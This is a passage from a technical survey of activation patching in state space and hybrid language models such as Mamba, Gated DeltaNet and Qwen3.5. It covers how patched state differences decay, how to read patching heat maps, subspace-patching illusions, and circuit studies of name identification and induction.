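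An attention layer can give a token the same weight whether it is 5 or 500 positions back, while in a recurrent state the token's contribution has decayed at every step in between. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) measured how strongly each token influences the last token. In the transformer Pythia, tokens near the beginning and the end had the most influence. In Mamba, the tokens nearest the last one had the most influence, and influence fell exponentially faster with distance than in Pythia.

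Mamba's simple rule does not hold for older recurrent networks. In an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before transformers, the gates depend on the previous step's output as well as the current token. A patch to the state therefore changes its own later decay, and its size alone does not predict how much of it remains. For example, in a simplified cell that multiplies its state $h$ by $1/(1+e^{-h})$ at each step, raising the state from 1 to 2 leaves a difference of 1.03 one step later, while raising it from −1 to 0 leaves a difference of 0.27.

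*ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) lists linear attention, Mamba-2, DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet as layers whose updates are linear in the state. Such layers can process a chunk of tokens in parallel because the state at the end of the chunk is a linear function of the state at its start, plus a constant. This linearity also makes the spread of a patch predictable. Some newer designs give up linearity for a more expressive memory. Loo and colleagues use a small neural network as the state and train it on each token, so a patch changes all later training steps. In *Switching Linear Attention* (Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), the layer divides each update among several memories, partly according to how well each one already predicts the new value, so a patch can redirect later writes.

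Delta-rule layers are linear in the state, but they multiply the difference by a matrix instead of a single decay factor. *SPARE* (Wan, Zheng and Chen, 2026) gives the update rule for Gated DeltaNet. If the key has length one, this rule implies that a write of strength $\beta$ leaves a fraction $1-\beta$ of the decayed old value under the same key. Content stored at right angles to that key decays but is otherwise unchanged.

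Suppose a patch changes the value stored under one key in a delta-rule layer, and a later token writes at full strength under a key whose cosine similarity to the first is 0.8. If we ignore decay, a query for the first key then returns 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the difference. A patch can therefore vanish within one token if the text repeats the subject, even when the decay factors are close to 1. In Mamba, a later write to a similar place adds new content without erasing the old difference, which shrinks only through decay.

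### Reading a heat map over positions

Researchers usually plot patching results as a grid, with one row per layer, one column per token position and a color for the effect of each patch. When the patches are to the state, neighboring cells in a row largely measure the same thing. Suppose the clean and corrupted runs differ by 1 in some channel at token 3, all later inputs to the layer are the same in both runs, and the decay is 0.9 per token. Patching the state at token 3 changes the channel at token 10 by 0.9⁷ = 0.48. By token 6 the two runs differ by only 0.73, but patching there also changes the channel at token 10 by 0.73 × 0.9⁴ = 0.48. If the layer uses the information only at token 10, every cell from token 3 to token 10 shows the same effect, even though the difference entered the state only at token 3.

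The gap between adjacent cells is more informative. When clean values go into the corrupted run, the state after a patch at $t$ differs from the state at $t$ after a patch at $t-1$ by

$$(a_t^{\text{clean}} - a_t^{\text{corr}}) \odot h_{t-1}^{\text{clean}} + (w_t^{\text{clean}} - w_t^{\text{corr}})$$

Patching the state at $t-1$ and patching it at $t$ lead to different states at $t$ only if the layer treats token $t$ differently in the two runs. If the effect is much larger when patching at $t$, token $t$ probably brought in relevant information. If the effect is smaller, the layer may have already passed the information on, because the earlier patch also changes the readout at $t-1$ and the later patch does not.

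Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found such a stripe in layer 39 of Mamba-370m. Patching the state had an effect from one token after the changed name through the last token of the prompt. One write near the name and one readout at the end could produce this stripe, so it is not enough to show that the tokens in between contribute to the computation.

A patch near the end of the prompt carries over the combined result of the whole prefix. *Refit the Probe* (2026) fine-tuned Mamba-130M on two tasks, parity (whether a count is odd or even) and nested brackets of two kinds. Replacing the residual stream after the second-to-last layer at the answer position recovered 97.5% of the gap in the correct answer's logit on parity and 98.4% on brackets, even though the corrupted history stayed in place. The same patch after the last layer necessarily recovered 100%, because only the final rescaling and the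 conversion to logits follow it.

The content of the prefix may also be hard to extract from a late state. *Lost in State Space* (2026) trained a classifier on the raw state after the last token to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The classifier put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class. A patch can therefore transfer information that a simple classifier fails to find, so a classifier's failure is weak evidence that patching the state will have no effect.

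When two prompts differ in length, a fixed-size state can still be copied between them, but the same column of the grid may hold a name in one prompt and a verb in the other. Aligning the columns by role, such as "last token of the name", corrects the labels, but an extra word between the name and the question still makes the stored difference decay further. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso averaged their grids over only three of their four sentence templates, those in which the names occupy the same positions. They also plotted each way of changing a name separately, because each one affects different positions.

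### Patching once, holding a value and freezing the rest

The usual state patch replaces a value once and lets the resulting difference decay. This tests whether the information at that position lasts long enough under the model's own dynamics to affect the answer. A researcher can instead hold the difference constant by restoring what has decayed after each token. If the answer changes only then, the later layers can use the information, but the state does not normally retain enough of it.

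Copying the full clean state at every later position also copies everything the clean run wrote after $p$, so the patch no longer tests position $p$ alone. Adding the same vector at every step is also a mistake, because the copies accumulate in the state. With a decay factor of 0.9, adding 1 per token brings the total close to 10.

Paulo and colleagues added their residual-stream steering vector at every position during generation, but in their text-generation examples they added the state steering vector only once, at the last token before the response. Adding the difference between "Use French" and "Write in English" just once led RWKV to tell a story about dogs in French. The vector may not have lasted through the whole story, however, since each French word also made further French more likely.

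Wang and Reid edited the state at every prompt position in the middle half of the layers, and each edit persisted into later states. Success rates from repeated edits like these are not directly comparable with those from a single patch. The same choice between single and repeated edits comes up in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) includes both replacements at a single site and replacements sustained over later passes. It checks whether the model then carries out the computation that the new state implies, which is a stricter test than checking whether its answer changes.

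Freezing values limits where a change can spread. One can find out which token uses the patched information by restoring the unpatched state a few positions later, which removes the difference within that layer from there on. If restoring it just before the last token cancels the effect, the effect depended on that layer having the information at the last token. If the effect remains, the layer had already passed the information on through an earlier readout. Sharma and colleagues froze values across layers instead of positions. They restored the clean residual stream at one token but kept $s$, $g$ or $o$ there at its corrupted value in all layers, to measure how much of the effect depended on each.

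It also helps to report the distance from the patch to the answer and the fraction of the difference that remains after that distance. Suppose two patches each have an indirect effect of 0.2, but 90% of the first difference and only 5% of the second reach the last token. A heat map of the effects shows them as equal, although the later layers respond far more strongly to what is left of the second, relative to its size. Dividing the effect by the remaining fraction gives only a rough correction, because the later layers are nonlinear.

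### How attention can bypass a patch in a hybrid model

In a hybrid model, decay no longer limits how far information travels. Suppose a researcher patches the state of a recurrent layer just after the name in the Pelé prompt, using the state from the Jordan prompt. The attention layers have already stored keys and values for "Pelé", and the last token can read them directly. The answer may stay "soccer" even if the patch transferred all the information about Jordan in the recurrent state. A change in the recurrent layer's output can also enter the keys and values of later attention layers, where it does not decay.

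Removing attention shows how much a hybrid can depend on this route. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled the attention layers of RecurrentGemma and Jamba, and accuracy at retrieving an item from the text fell to 0%. Keeping 15% of the attention heads was enough for near-perfect retrieval. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, disabled nine attention heads in the hybrid Zamba2-7B and left the recurrent layers unchanged. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, where guessing gives 25%.

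*Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) found that removing the recurrent layers from Qwen3.5 damages ordinary language modeling more than removing attention does, although removing attention does more damage to retrieval.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, used patching to test the division between attention and recurrence. They ran a hybrid model on two contexts, each with its own small dictionary and an instruction to answer in a particular language. They then combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent states from the other and asked for a dictionary entry. In Qwen3.5-4B, every answer gave the value from the context that supplied the cache, in the language requested in the context that supplied the states. In Falcon-H1-34B, about 72% of answers did so. Patching only the states and checking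 only the dictionary value would have missed the states' effect on the language of the answer.

A software fault can produce the same false result. Afendulev and colleagues warn that many public implementations use a restored state only when they process one token at a time. Given several tokens at once, they silently restart from a state of zeros. To detect this, Afendulev and colleagues compare the logits after a restored state with those after a state of zeros. In one model, the largest difference was 0.0000 when they fed in several tokens at once and 12.1 when they fed them in one by one. A control that takes both cache and state from the same context doesn't reveal the fault, because the cache alone can produce the right answer.

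Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found what looks like the opposite. Their prompts contain a dictionary of eight pairs and a question about one pair. Just before the last token, they replaced the states of three consecutive recurrent layers in Qwen3.5-9B with those from a prompt that had the same dictionary but a different question. The model then answered the other prompt's question in 99% of cases.

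The timing of the patch explains the difference. Afendulev and colleagues exchanged the states before the model read the question, when they could carry information only about the context. Zeng and colleagues exchanged them after the question, when the states held which entry the model should look up. The next attention layer used that information to form its query and took the value from its own cache. Copying the states of the first group of recurrent layers, or of the group just before the critical one, had no effect.

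Removing the same three layers' contribution gave a misleading result because two later attention layers recovered the answer. Accuracy stayed at 100%, even though the next attention layer's weight on the right dictionary entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. Zeng and colleagues attribute this recovery to later recurrent layers, which carry a weaker signal of what the question asks. When the critical layers are intact, their stronger signal overrides the weaker one, so replacing their content changes the answer even though removing it does not.

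The table gives their results for six Qwen3.5 models. The first column of results shows accuracy after they removed the critical groups of recurrent layers. The second shows how often they redirected the answer by copying in those groups' outputs at the last token from a prompt with a different question.

| Model | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 41% | 100% |
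| 4B | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 92% | 98% |
| 27B | 100% | 98% |
| 35B-A3B | 34% | 75% |

In models of up to 9B parameters, copying a single group of recurrent layers was enough to redirect the answer. In the two largest models, the researchers had to copy several groups at once. In the 0.8B and 9B models, copying the output of any one layer in the critical group redirected none of the answers, so a heat map of single-layer patches would have missed the mechanism. Backup does not simply grow with model size, since the 35B-A3B model, which activates only 3 billion of its parameters for each token, lost most of its accuracy.

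The recurrent layers after a hybrid's last attention layer are not subject to this bypass, because no later attention layer can restore the original information. Kale and colleagues patched these layers in seven hybrids, using stories in which, for example, the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. At the last token, they replaced the states with those from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped locations. In four hybrids, this raised the odds of Alice's new location over her old one by a factor of up to 2.7, but it did not change the top-ranked answer, because the last attention layer had already put the original answer several logits ahead.

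They then repeated the test without that attention layer's update at the last token. In Nemotron-H, the share of stories in which the new location replaced the original as the top answer rose by 22 percentage points. It rose by 11 points in Granite-4.0-H-Small and by less than 5 in the other two. The states held the same information in both tests, so the difference measures how much of their effect the attention layer had hidden. The remaining three hybrids showed no effect. One of them, Nemotron-H-47B, has the same kind of recurrent layer as Nemotron-H, so we cannot tell from the architecture alone whether a model reads facts from its state at this point.

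## Replacing the whole state or only part of it

In Mamba-2.8b, patching the whole state at one layer replaces 5,120 × 16 = 81,920 numbers. If the model's answer changes, the state held information that affects the answer, but this doesn't show which numbers held it.

### What a whole-state swap brings along

Suppose the clean prompt is "Alice is in the garden. Bob is in the kitchen. Alice is in the" and the corrupted prompt puts Alice in the attic and Bob in the cellar. Copying the clean state into the corrupted run just before the last sentence brings over both people's locations. If the model now answers "garden", the layer may have stored the garden as Alice's location, or it may have stored only that the text mentioned a garden, which would make the word more likely for anyone.

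The choice of prompts can narrow down which information in the patched state causes the effect. If the prompts differ only in Alice's location, the patch doesn't test information about Bob's. In Kale and colleagues' stories, Alice and Bob swap locations. Both versions mention the same places, so a difference in which places are mentioned can't explain the effect.

Even then, the patch both brings in the clean location and removes the corrupted one, and either could account for a change in the answer. It also does not show whether the location is stored in a few channels or spread over all of them.

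### How facts overlap in the state

The recall circuit that Koren and colleagues found, in which a layer stores "3" under "dog", helps explain why changing one fact alone is difficult. Their minimal version has only an embedding, a convolution over two tokens, a state without decay and an output projection. If the state had a separate cell for every possible pair of words, recall would be perfect, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words would need 2.5 billion cells. Trained models instead compress every key and value into a short vector and add all the pairs into the same array:

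$$h = \sum_{n=1}^{F} k_n v_n^\top$$

Here $F$ is the number of pairs, $k_n$ has $N$ entries (the state size per channel) and $v_n$ has $d$ entries (the embedding size). If all keys have length one, a query for key $m$ returns

$$h^\top k_m = v_m + \sum_{n \neq m} (k_n^\top k_m)\, v_n$$

The sum on the right is interference from the other pairs. Two random unit-length keys typically have an overlap of about $\pm 1/\sqrt N$, which is $\pm 0.25$ for the 16 state values of the original Mamba.

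The required state size follows from how this interference adds up. To choose an answer, the model compares the result with the vector of every word in the vocabulary. The right word scores about 1. Each unrelated pair adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{Nd}$ to a wrong word's score, and since the errors have random signs, $F$ pairs add up to about $\sqrt{F/(Nd)}$. With $V$ words to compare, the largest error is about $\sqrt{2\ln V}$ times the typical one. The right word therefore usually wins if

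$$Nd > 2F \ln V$$

State size times embedding size must grow in proportion to the number of facts times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Koren and colleagues also prove that any recurrent model with a fixed-size state needs at least this rate of growth if each number has a fixed precision. Doubling the number of facts or squaring the vocabulary size doubles the requirement.

For a single query after the list of pairs, they approximate the probability of a correct answer as

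$$p \approx \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{F+N}} - \sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a state size of 64 and an embedding size of 1,024, the formula gives 99.9% for 1,000 pairs, 84% for 2,000, 49% for 3,000 and 26% for 4,000. Trained linear models followed this curve closely. Full Mamba layers followed it too, after Koren and colleagues adjusted one constant to fit the data. In pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, accuracy also fell as the prompt listed more pairs, but this is only a qualitative match.

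The raw state of such a model looks random. To read it, Koren and colleagues multiply it on one side by the query vector that each word in the vocabulary would produce, and on the other by the projection that turns the layer's output into word scores. This gives a table with a row and a column for every word. The entry for "dog" and "3" is the score that "3" would get if the prompt ended in "dog". In the trained models, the large entries closely matched the pairs in the prompt.

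This reading uses products of weight matrices because the individual numbers in the simplified model's state have no fixed meaning. Rotating the internal coordinates and adjusting the weights to match can change every number in the state without changing the output. In a full Mamba layer, SiLU, the decay and the output gate act on each channel separately, which rules out most such rotations. Patching individual channels therefore makes more sense there than in the simplified model.

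Overwriting a block of numbers in a shared array affects every fact stored in it. Changing only the value of pair $m$ from $v_m$ to $v'_m$ requires adding $k_m (v'_m - v_m)^\top$ to the state, and even that changes the readout for another key $k_n$ by $(k_m^\top k_n)(v'_m - v_m)$. If the overlap $k_m^\top k_n$ is 0.25, the readout for $k_n$ shifts by a quarter of the change in value. The old value interfered with that fact to a similar degree, so replacing it does not make the state noisier on average, but adding the new value without removing the old one does. In either case, a researcher who changes one fact should also check the model's answers about the others.

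### Exchanging one token's write

The state update makes it possible to isolate what one position added. Let $a_t$ be the decay at position $t$ and $w_t$ the write. If the state starts at zero, applying the update repeatedly gives

$$h_t = \sum_{u=1}^{t} (a_{u+1} \odot \cdots \odot a_t) \odot w_u$$

so the state is a sum of all past writes, each multiplied by the decays that came after it. To replace the write at position $p$ with $w'_p$ from another run, one subtracts the old term and adds the new one:

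$$\tilde h_t = h_t + (a_{p+1} \odot \cdots \odot a_t) \odot (w'_p - w_p)$$

The code needs to add $w'_p - w_p$ to the state only once, right after position $p$, because the layer applies the later decays itself. For example, suppose a state entry receives writes of 2, 1 and 3 at three tokens, with a decay of 0.9 per step. It ends at 0.81 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 + 3 = 5.52. Replacing the middle write with −1 lowers it by 0.9 × 2, to 3.72, and leaves the other two tokens' contributions unchanged.

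Even if the layer's state was the same in both runs before $p$, a whole-state patch at $p$ differs from a write exchange because it also adds $(a'_p - a_p) \odot h_{p-1}$, the difference in how much older content the two tokens erased. If the earlier text also differs, the patch carries over the resulting differences in the state. If a whole-state patch changes the answer and a write exchange at the same position does not, the relevant information probably came from an earlier position or from a difference in erasure.

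The new write must use the same key as the write it replaces. For example, if the list is "cat 6 dog 3 fox 8" and the query is "dog", replacing the write for "dog 3" with the one from the same position in "cat 6 dog 5 fox 8" makes the minimal circuit output "5". A write from a list with "fox 5" at that position would store the 5 under "fox" and leave "dog" with no value.

The short convolution also passes each token on to the next few positions, so one token can affect several writes. The minimal circuit, for example, also stores "fox" under "3" when it reaches "fox", and exchanging only the write at "3" leaves that link in place. In the original Mamba, replacing a token's whole contribution through the convolution can require exchanging the writes at four positions. In higher layers, the write at "3" may also contain information about much earlier words that lower layers have moved into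 the residual stream there, in which case the exchange isolates a position in the text but not the word there.

In a delta-rule layer such as Gated DeltaNet, the same method works if the two runs differ only in the value they write. If the keys differ too, the token erases different content in each run, and the researcher has to decide whether to copy that erasure along with the write.

The replacement can also come from many prompts instead of one. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced the representations of names with averages over many prompts and found evidence that layer 39 of Mamba-370m stores names linearly. One can also edit the state with a write constructed by hand.

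### Channels, heads and single units

When it is unclear which token matters, researchers can divide the state by its coordinates instead. Giulianelli, Harding, Mohnert and colleagues (2018) did this with an LSTM before Mamba existed. In *Under the Hood*, they trained classifiers to predict from the LSTM's activations whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. When a classifier's prediction was wrong, they shifted the activations in the direction that corrected it. The LSTM then predicted the right verb form more often, which is evidence that the information the classifiers had found also influenced the model's predictions.

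In *The Emergence of Number and Syntax Units in LSTM Language Models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski, Desbordes and colleagues (2019) disabled single units in a 1,300-unit model and found two that mattered greatly for matching a verb's form to a subject many words away.

Mamba-2 has a natural intermediate unit, the head, which is a group of channels with the same decay. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, tested whether the important heads can be identified from their activity. They selected heads whose step size rises strongly at the beginning-of-text token, set those heads' output gates to zero, and compared the damage with that from doing the same to random sets of equal size.

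In the original Mamba with 130 million parameters, disabling the selected channels raised the loss on the first eight tokens by 3.76 nats more than disabling random ones. This is a very large effect, since each nat divides the probability of the correct token by 2.7 on average. In Mamba-2, selecting heads by their activity did not identify a unique set. Jiang and Zhang found a second set that shared only 13 of 254 heads with the first, and disabling it did at least as much damage. If they had compared the first set only with random heads, it would have looked like the location of the mechanism.

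The site of the intervention also mattered. In Mamba-2, heads were selected for their large step size at the first token, but changing their step size altered the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing their output altered it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. Disabling these heads reduced the retrieval of an item hidden in a text of 1,024 tokens from 30 correct answers out of 30 to none. The heads were therefore important for the model's behavior, but their large step size at the first token doesn't seem to be the reason.

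### Testing necessity and sufficiency separately

A relevant part of the state need not line up with channels or heads. It can be a subspace, a set of directions that each combine many numbers. Let $P$ be the projection onto the chosen part. For a set of channels, $P$ keeps their numbers and sets all others to zero. The test for sufficiency copies only this part from the clean run into the corrupted one:

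$$\tilde h = h^{\text{corr}} + P\,(h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{corr}})$$

The test for necessity copies it in the opposite direction:

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{clean}} - P\,(h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{corr}})$$

The second state has clean values everywhere except in the chosen part. Copying the clean value of everything except that part into the corrupted run would produce the same state, but the states of other layers would be corrupted instead of clean. If the part fails the test for necessity, the clean states of other layers may be supplying the same information.

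Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, looked for groups of dimensions in Mamba that carry task-relevant information. They found these groups with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct activations from a smaller set of features, and with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations. They then copied each group's values from a reference input into a test input at the same layer and measured the change in the model's output. Separately, they set the group to zero and measured how much performance fell.

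| Groups found by | Causal effect | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Linear probes | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Mohan and colleagues conclude that no group is sufficient by itself and that Mamba's behavior depends on several groups working together. The figures fit this view, but they describe sufficiency as a comparison between the patched output and the unpatched one, so a score of 0.58 does not mean that a patch restored 58% of the gap between a clean and a corrupted run. The necessity score comes from setting values to zero. These dimensions may rarely be zero, so this can remove more than the information in question.

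The groups also appear to come from an activation vector of 768 numbers, the width of the 130-million-parameter model, while the recurrent state of one layer has 1,536 × 16 = 24,576 numbers. The results therefore do not establish which parts of the full state are necessary or sufficient.

In the same paper, Mohan and colleagues searched layer 20 for dimensions that vary strongly with the step size and found 668, or 87% of the vector. Setting them to zero one at a time reduced next-token accuracy by at least 2% for 435 of them. They call the result a bottleneck, but a set this large barely narrows down where the information is.

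They also multiplied the activations of 435 dimensions by 5 and those of another 155 by 2. This kind of scaling improved performance by 8.27% on average across seven models and six benchmarks. On one instruction-following benchmark, accuracy was 72.5% both without scaling and with the chosen dimensions scaled, but it fell to 67.0% when random dimensions were scaled instead and to 33.5% when those with the highest variance were. The selection method avoided harmful dimensions in this test but did not produce a gain.

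### When a patch activates an unused pathway

A subspace patch can also change the answer through a route that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Only the third unit normally carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is not connected to the output, and the second could affect the output but is always 0.

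Suppose $x$ is 1 and we patch from a run where it is 5, along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The difference between the runs is (4, 0, 4). Its projection onto this direction is (2, 2, 0), so the patched units are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the run where $x$ is 5, even though the patch leaves the third unit unchanged. The patch uses the difference in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one.

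Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one in which John gives a book to Mary. They used distributed alignment search, an optimization method, to find a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first. They searched both the hidden units of a feed-forward block that earlier work had judged unimportant for the task and the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference is gone, and above that the model favors the wrong name on average.

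| What they patched | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect came from a component that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the entire block had no such effect. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. Later layers as a whole read every direction of the residual stream, so "disconnected" there means not read by the three attention heads that mainly copy the name. Makelov and colleagues still found an effective direction in the feed-forward block after replacing its weights with random ones, so the effect does not require anything the block has learned.

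Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They show that the direction the network uses to compute its output can also fail the test. In the three-unit network, removing the disconnected part of the third unit's direction reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8. The output drops because the remaining vector is shorter. Rescaling that vector to length one brings the output back to 5, but the misleading direction, treated the same way, also gives 5. The toy network has only one output, so the rescaled test amounts to patching the whole layer and cannot distinguish the two directions.

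Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as finding nothing relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same signal, so a consistent shift of nearly half the preference is significant for a single component. On factual prompts, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only force one particular answer, and they ask for many training pairs and separate test pairs. This objection does not apply to the task with names, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and sentence templates.

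Their results agree that the residual stream is a better place to search than the feed-forward block. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and changed the answer in 70% of cases in the residual stream but only 4% in the feed-forward block. The remaining dispute is whether a direction that affects the output only when patched should count as part of the model's mechanism. It should not count when the aim is to locate where Mamba stores a fact, because that means finding out what the model does in an ordinary run.

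The Mamba layer has similar disconnected directions. Its output projection maps 5,120 numbers to 2,560, so at least half of the directions in the gated SSM output cannot affect the residual stream. In the state, which directions are disconnected depends on the text that follows. At each token, the layer reads a channel's 16 state numbers along a single direction, $C_t$, so the other 15 directions have no effect there. They may still have an effect at a later token, unless the patch is at the last position.

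For example, suppose a channel has two state numbers and $C$ = (1, 0) at the last token. Its state is (0, 2) in the clean run and (0, −2) in the corrupted run, so the readout is 0 in both. Patching the clean state into the corrupted run along the diagonal direction adds (2, 2) and gives (2, 0). The readout is now 2, which neither run produced.

Comparing the patched readouts with those of ordinary runs can expose such cases. Another control is to patch the whole state at the same site. If patching a small part of the state has a strong effect and patching the whole has none, the partial patch may be activating an unused pathway, although it could also be separating two contributions that normally cancel. Jiang and Zhang's results show the need for a third control, which is to search for other sets of the same size that work equally well.

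Researchers can also choose the subspace without measuring its effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into* (2025) describes a method that divides activations into subspaces without labels or patching. In GPT-2, these subspaces corresponded closely to variables in known circuits. If the method also works on recurrent states, researchers could use patching to test such subspaces rather than to select them.

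## Locating a mechanism by patching: names, induction and associative recall

Three groups of researchers have used patching to trace how a Mamba model solves a task, from prompt to answer. In these tasks, the model works out who receives a gift, continues a repeated sequence, or looks up the value listed under a key. All three groups found that the most important layer stores information about a word one position after that word.

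### Finding the missing name

In indirect object identification, a model must complete a prompt such as "Then, Anna, Mark and Paul went to the station. Anna and Paul gave a book to" with "Mark", the one name that the second sentence leaves out. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied this task in Mamba-370m, the smallest Mamba model that does it well, with an accuracy of about 96%. They used three names because two-name prompts were too easy and gave misleading results.

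They corrupted the prompts in five ways, each of which changes one token and the right answer. Three replace the recipient's name with a new one, one for each position the name can have in the list. The other two change a name in the second sentence. For example, if that sentence begins "Anna and Mark gave", the answer becomes "Paul".

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first searched over whole layers. They replaced one layer's input at one position with its corrupted value, measured the normalized logit difference over 80 prompts, and repeated this for every layer and position. Of the 48 layers, numbered 0 to 47, layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. The same two stood out when the researchers set each layer's output to zero. Most other layers mattered much less. The researchers could remove about half the layers with little loss of accuracy by taking them out one at a time, always choosing the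 layer whose removal did the least harm.

To find out which layers need to move information between tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first blocked this movement by corrupting the convolution's input $x$ at all positions in all layers. They then repeatedly unblocked whichever layer improved accuracy the most, until accuracy reached about 90%. They always unblocked layer 39 first, and every final set of unblocked layers also included layer 15. Layer 0 was missing from 82% of the sets, so it mostly processes each token in place.

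A search like this finds one set of layers that works, and there may be others, as with the heads of Mamba-2 in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*. But layer 39 came first for every corruption and sentence template, so it is probably not an accident of the search.

### From the name to the state

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso compared the write at each token with the states at other positions to find out when a name enters layer 39's state. The writes that stayed visible in later states came one token after each name, or after the first token if the name had several.

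Patches gave causal evidence that the model uses these writes, which such a similarity alone does not provide. The previous-token tap at the position after the name was the one that mattered, so layer 39's own convolution moves the name forward one position. State patches also had an effect only from that position onward.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then tested whether they could rewrite a name at that position. They recorded the SSM input $c$ one token after each name in a large set of prompts. For every name and every place in the sentence, they averaged 50 to 100 of these vectors. If "Mark" is at position $p$, they could change it to "Emma" by subtracting one average and adding another:

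$$\tilde c_{p+1} = c_{p+1} - \mu_{\text{Mark},i} + \mu_{\text{Emma},j}$$

Here $i$ is the position of "Mark" among the five names in the prompt, and $j$ is the position of "Emma" in the prompts used for her average. This edit gave the new name a higher logit than the original in more than 95% of cases. Replacing $c_{p+1}$ outright with the average for "Emma" worked less well, presumably because it also discards the vector's information about the neighboring words.

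The result suggests that layer 39 does not need a second copy of the name from the name's own position, since changing the vector at $p+1$ was enough. The representation of a name also seems roughly additive, because an average from other prompts works in a new one. However, the 95% figure is based on comparing only two names, so it does not measure how often the new name became the model's top answer.

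Averages from the first three places were interchangeable. For example, an average for "Emma" as the first name in the list still worked when Ensign and Garriga-Alonso inserted it at the third place. The model may not record the order of the list, or later layers may still work when the position is wrong. The researchers did not test which is true.

The fourth and fifth names were much less compatible with the first three. They are second mentions, and the model has to identify who appears twice to find the person who appears once. Layer 39's convolution cannot supply this information because it reaches back only two tokens, and both the third and the fifth name follow the word "and". The next word differs ("went" after the third name, "gave" after the fifth), but the first three names also precede different words and are still interchangeable. An earlier layer must therefore have marked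 the repeated names.

### From the state to the answer

Patching the state of layer 39 affects the answer up to the last token, so the layer keeps the names until then. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso patched the layer's output $o$ at each position to find out where it passes the names on, and only patching at the last position had an effect.

They checked this with edge attribution patching, a faster method that estimates the effect of every connection between layers at once. For the connection from layer $i$ to layer $j$ at position $t$, the estimate is

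$$\big(o^{(i),\text{corrupted}}_t - o^{(i)}_t\big)^\top \nabla_{r^{(j)}_t} M$$

where $M$ is the normalized logit difference. The first factor is the change that a patch would make to layer $j$'s input, and the gradient estimates how much that change would affect the score. The method needs a few passes through the model instead of a separate run for each of the 1,128 pairs of layers. Because a gradient describes only small changes, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also averaged gradients over several partial patches.

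The smallest set of connections that preserved an accuracy of 85% still included some from layer 39 at earlier positions, all with very low scores. Removing these lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 83.8% and the normalized logit difference from 0.877 to 0.873. Layer 39 therefore delivers nearly all of its useful output at the last token. The removed connections may be spurious, or other parts of the model may have compensated for their loss.

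Several parts of the mechanism are still unknown. At the last token, layer 39 receives input from seven layers between 28 and 38, but Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not determine what each contributes. They also did not work out what layer 15 does, how the layers after 39 turn its output into a name, or why the convolution shifts names at all.

In larger models, a lot of preparation can precede the decisive layers, and patching one important layer cannot reveal it. In their phonebook task, Yarden and colleagues trained classifiers on each layer's representation of an entry's last digit to detect whether it was the requested entry. The classifiers succeeded within one or two layers when the word "target" preceded the entry, but needed nearly ten without it. The step sizes took even longer to reflect the difference, improving over roughly ten further layers.

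Patching gives a different pattern of results on a similar task in GPT-2 small, a transformer. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports patching clean residual-stream values into a corrupted run at 12 layers and 15 positions. Restoring the recipient's name at its own position helped throughout the network, while the last position became important only in layers 10 and 11. Attention can fetch a name directly from its original position, so the model does not need to move it one token forward.

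However, the comparison is between different sites. Patching layer 39's input in Mamba can also have an effect at the name's own position, because the convolution reads the name from there. The shift is visible only at sites after the convolution.

### Induction in Mamba-130m

Wang and colleagues gave Mamba-130m random sequences of the form "A B … A", where the model should answer "B". They replaced values in the clean run with corrupted ones, mostly from sequences with a different B, and measured the change in B's logit. Layer 17's state had by far the largest effect of those they patched just before the second A, so they traced its contents back to $c$ and then to $x$.

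The table shows the average drop in B's logit in layer 17, except in the column for layer 20. In the column for $x$ at A, the corrupted sequence had a different A instead of a different B. When B's logit drops by 8, its odds fall by a factor of about 3,000 relative to any word whose logit stays the same.

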